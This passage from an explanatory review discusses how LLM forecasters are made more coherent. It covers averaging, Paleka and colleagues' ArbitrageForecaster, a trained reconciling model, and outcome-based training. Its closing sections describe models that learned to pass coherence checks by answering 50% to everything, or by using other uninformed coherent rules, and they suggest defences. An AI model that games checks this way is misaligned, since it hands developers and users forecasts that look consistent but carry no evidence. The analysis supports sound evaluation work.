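Averaging repeated answers to one question can improve both coherence and accuracy. The squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors, and the difference is the variance of the answers. If a model answers 50% in one run and 70% in another, a forecast of 60% has a Brier score 0.01 lower than the average score of the two answers, whoever wins. Averaging would improve GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts little because its answers are so steady, but it could improve a more erratic model's forecasts a lot.

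When a model compares two texts, averaging its answers over both orders, with the same formula as the symmetrised forecast, can remove the effect of order. Fathullah and Gales tested this by having small models rank 16 summaries of each news article and comparing the rankings with human ratings. They also measured how many comparisons were needed to reach 90% of the agreement with humans that a standard method achieves with all 240. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model judged relevance and the program chose the most informative pairs first, averaging reduced that number from about 35 to about 24. It helped in most of the other cases too. But each averaged comparison takes two queries. If the published count treats the two orders as one comparison, the averaged version needs nearly 50 queries, more than the 35 needed without averaging.

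### ArbitrageForecaster

Paleka and colleagues turned their market-maker measure into a method for repairing forecasts, which they call ArbitrageForecaster. To answer "Will A win?" with a repair based on negation, the program takes three steps:

1. It has a language model write the negated question.
2. It asks the base model both questions separately.
3. It calculates the coherent prices that would earn a bettor the guaranteed profit V, and returns the price for the original question.

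If the base model answers 60% to the original question and 55% to its negation, the program returns 52.6%, the log-odds average calculated earlier.

The repaired forecasts can still contradict each other. When a user asks the negated question, the program negates that question in turn, and the result may not have the same wording as the original. With paraphrases, for example, suppose a question gets 50%, its paraphrase 60%, and the paraphrase of that paraphrase 70%. The program repairs the first forecast to about 55% and the second to about 65%, so they are still ten points apart.

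Paleka and colleagues therefore apply the program repeatedly, with each level after the first repairing the forecasts from the level before. They prove that the violation shrinks to zero if the forecasts converge to limits strictly between 0 and 1. The number of model calls grows quickly. Negation alone needs two base forecasts at the first level and 16 at the fourth. Using all ten checks would take 49 model calls per question at the first level and almost six million at the fourth, at an estimated cost of about $2,500 per question even with the cheap GPT-4o-mini. They tested only a few versions.

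The table compares GPT-4o-mini with three of them on the news questions. The negation and paraphrasing versions use four levels. The last version applies the expected-evidence check four times, each time with a new related event, such as rain. This check requires A's chance of winning to equal the average of A's chances with and without the event, weighted by how likely the event is. All figures except the Brier scores are averages of V.

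| | GPT-4o-mini alone | Repaired on negation | Repaired on paraphrasing | Repaired on expected evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Limits on P(X and Y) | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Conditional, two events | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.173 |

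Repairing on negation cut the negation violation by almost 90%, but the violation on the conditional check doubled and the total over all ten checks rose by half. The Brier score also got worse, mostly at the first level, where it was already 0.204.

A model that misreads the negation of a complicated question could produce this pattern. Suppose it gives A a 40% chance of winning the semi-final and a 30% chance of winning both the semi-final and the final. If it takes "Will A fail to win both?" to mean losing both, it might answer 40%, which implies a 60% chance of winning both. The repair then raises the 30% to about 45%, which is higher than the 40% chance it gave A of winning the semi-final. Paleka and colleagues did not test this explanation.

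The other two repairs lowered the Brier score, by 5% and 6%. Paleka and colleagues still conclude that the method does not reliably improve accuracy or results on the checks it does not target. Some of the gain may be unrelated to coherence. The expected-evidence version combines 13 forecasts for each question, and a plain average of 13 answers might have done as well. A fair test would give both methods the same number of queries.

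### Why a guaranteed gain can disappear

The result for negation seems to conflict with the Brier identity, by which replacing two incoherent answers with the symmetrised forecast always lowers the average score by d²/4. But that guarantee covers the average over both questions. The improvement on each question separately is:

question about A: d²/4 + d(m − x)

question about B: d²/4 − d(m − x)

Here x is 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The terms with m − x cancel in the average, but on a single question either one can outweigh d²/4. In the tennis example, if A wins, the score on A's question worsens from 0.16 to 0.2256, while the score on B's improves from 0.3025 to 0.2256. A tester who scored only A's question would see the score get clearly worse.

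Over many matches, the gains and losses on questions about A need not balance. Suppose A wins 70% of the matches in which a model gives A 70% and B 50%. The answers about A are right, and those about B are 20 points too high. Averaging the 70% with the 50% implied by the answer about B gives A 60%. The expected Brier score then rises from 0.21 to 0.22 on the questions about A and falls from 0.25 to 0.22 on those about B, so the average for the pair improves from 0.23 to 0.22 even though the answers about A get worse.

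Paleka and colleagues scored accuracy on the original questions, most of which probably read more naturally than the negations, which a model wrote. If GPT-4o-mini was less accurate on the negations, the repair mixed less accurate forecasts into more accurate ones.

Their repair also averages in log-odds, which guarantees a better logarithmic score over the two questions but not a better Brier score. For example, suppose a model gives A a 1% chance when asked about A, and gives B a 50% chance when asked about B, which implies 50% for A. The ordinary average of the two chances for A is 25.5%, while the log-odds average is 9.1%. If A wins, the two original answers have an average Brier score of 0.615. The ordinary average improves this to 0.555, but the log-odds average worsens it to 0.826.

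Ordinary averaging could have guaranteed only a small gain for GPT-4o-mini's negated pairs. V is never smaller than d², so an average V of 0.036 means that the guaranteed gain, d²/4, averaged at most 0.009. At the first level, the repair raised the Brier score by 0.019, about twice that maximum.

A user who asks about each side equally often receives the guaranteed gain. Someone who always asks about the favourite, or always uses the wording that produces the model's best forecasts, may be better off with the original answer.

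### Training a model to reconcile its answers

If a repair uses only the numbers, there is no way to tell which answer deserves more trust. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a model to also use the reasoning behind the forecasts. GPT-5.1 made the initial forecasts and could search for news published before each question's release. For every question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the negation, a set of alternative outcomes of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of broader and narrower events. GPT-5.1 forecast each of these independently. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then read all the forecasts in the group and their reasoning, and gave a new probability for each question.

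The training gave roughly equal weight to three penalties: the Brier score on the original questions, the incoherence within each group, and the distance from GPT-5.1's forecasts. Yuan and colleagues tested the trained model on 1,587 later questions. The Brier score fell 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and the squared error on negations fell 89%, from 0.047 to 0.005. If that error is the average of d², the typical excess or shortfall fell from about 22 percentage points to 7.

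The table compares this method with three simpler ones. The violations cover negations and sets of alternative outcomes.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Nearest coherent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

Coherence was a poor guide to accuracy among the four methods. The two that made the forecasts perfectly coherent were the least accurate, and one of them was less accurate than GPT-5.1's original answers. Averaging ten runs improved accuracy more than either of these, although it removed less than half of the incoherence.

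Without access to the reasoning behind the forecasts, the trained model's improvement shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, about the same as from moving to the nearest coherent forecasts. For example, suppose one session misses the report of tennis player A's wrist injury and gives A a 60% chance of winning, while the other finds the report and gives B 55%. Averaging the two forecasts gives A 52.5%. A model that reads both explanations can instead settle on 45% for A, because only the second forecast takes the injury into account.

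The 2.8% gain from the nearest coherent forecasts also fits the arithmetic above. If d² averaged 0.047, averaging each original forecast with its negation would have guaranteed a gain of about 0.012 over both questions. Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts, which also had to satisfy other constraints, improved the score on the original questions by only 0.004. GPT-5.1 may well have forecast the original questions better than the ones Claude wrote.

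The whole 9.3% should not be credited to coherence, because the training rewarded accuracy directly. The model could learn to correct overconfidence or recognise weak arguments as well as to make its probabilities add up. Still, this is the best evidence so far that one system can become much more coherent and more accurate at the same time.

### Training on outcomes alone

Training can also improve coherence when the reward doesn't measure it. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models on about 50,000 questions that other models had written from news articles. The questions were open-ended, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister by a certain date. The model named a person and gave a probability q that the name was correct. Its reward combined a point for accuracy with a version of the Brier score: 1 −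 (1 − q)² for a correct name and −q² for a wrong one.

The trained 8-billion-parameter model matched much larger proprietary models in accuracy and calibration. The training also made its forecasts much more consistent on the long-range checks of Paleka and colleagues, although the reward did not target consistency.

That improvement may not carry over to side swaps. A model that chooses its own answer to "Who will win?" never has to forecast an event that someone else has named, or forecast the same contest from the other side. Such training therefore does not directly discourage a tilt toward or against the named event. Adding "Will A win?" and "Will B win?" as separate yes-or-no questions would discourage it, because by the Brier identity their average score includes a penalty of d²/4.

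That penalty is small compared with the random variation from who wins, which affects only the other term, (m − x)². One advantage of a separate coherence penalty is that a developer can compute it exactly, without waiting for outcomes. Andrews proposes using the guaranteed betting profit as such a penalty, alongside other training signals. Andrews and Sarkar add that rewarding a group of answers together could encourage a model to reason through related events, as it seems to do when one query includes them all.

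In 2023, Betz and Richardson made language models trained on synthetic data more coherent by training them further on their own outputs. Andrews reports that in 2025 Lee and colleagues proposed training forecasters with extra rewards for consistency. In 2026, Kim and colleagues trained on a measure of self-consistency and reduced violations of another requirement, roughly that forecasts should not drift in a predictable direction. These results show that training can change coherence, but they don't show how much accuracy a coherence reward adds to training that already rewards accuracy.

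### Learning only to pass the check

A model can reduce a coherence penalty to zero by answering 50% to every question, regardless of the evidence. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 models of up to 14 billion parameters on the outcomes of past questions, without any coherence reward, and let them read old versions of Wikipedia articles. The models consistently ended up doing this, for a Brier score of 0.25.

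Levy's explanation is that single outcomes are too noisy a signal for training at that scale. A forecast of 60% can be exactly right and still get a poor score when the event does not happen. In a note added in October 2026, Levy also says that the outcome-based results are weaker because the training method included a step that other researchers later found to harm calibration. Training on prediction-market prices worked better than training on outcomes. A coherence penalty based on side swaps would not have prevented the collapse, because answering 50% to both sides already incurs no penalty.

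More complicated checks don't completely remove the problem. If there are four possible champions, a model can't pass by giving each one 50%, but it can pass by giving each one 25% and each negation 75%. Yuan and colleagues' training method discourages this because its other two penalties grow when forecasts are inaccurate or move far from GPT-5.1's.

Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing checks at random during training, or having a second model look for checks that the first is likely to fail. Andrews makes a similar suggestion and would also describe the same problem in several ways, so that a model can't succeed by memorising one wording. Both ideas make a shortcut harder to learn, but a model that follows any coherent rule, however uninformed, would still pass the checks.

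A developer who trains on side swaps should therefore keep some other tests out of training. Conditional questions are a good choice because a model that answers 50% to everything fails them. ArbitrageForecaster's repair on negation would have looked like a success on negated pairs alone, but the doubled violation on conditional questions would have shown the damage before any outcomes were known. To find out whether m has improved, the developer needs results from contests the model has not seen.

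Training models on a coherence check can also make the check less useful for predicting accuracy. The correlations between coherence and accuracy come from models that had probably not been trained on these particular tests. Once developers train on them, a small excess may reflect that training instead of greater knowledge of the contest, so the correlation in older models gives little reason to expect better forecasts.
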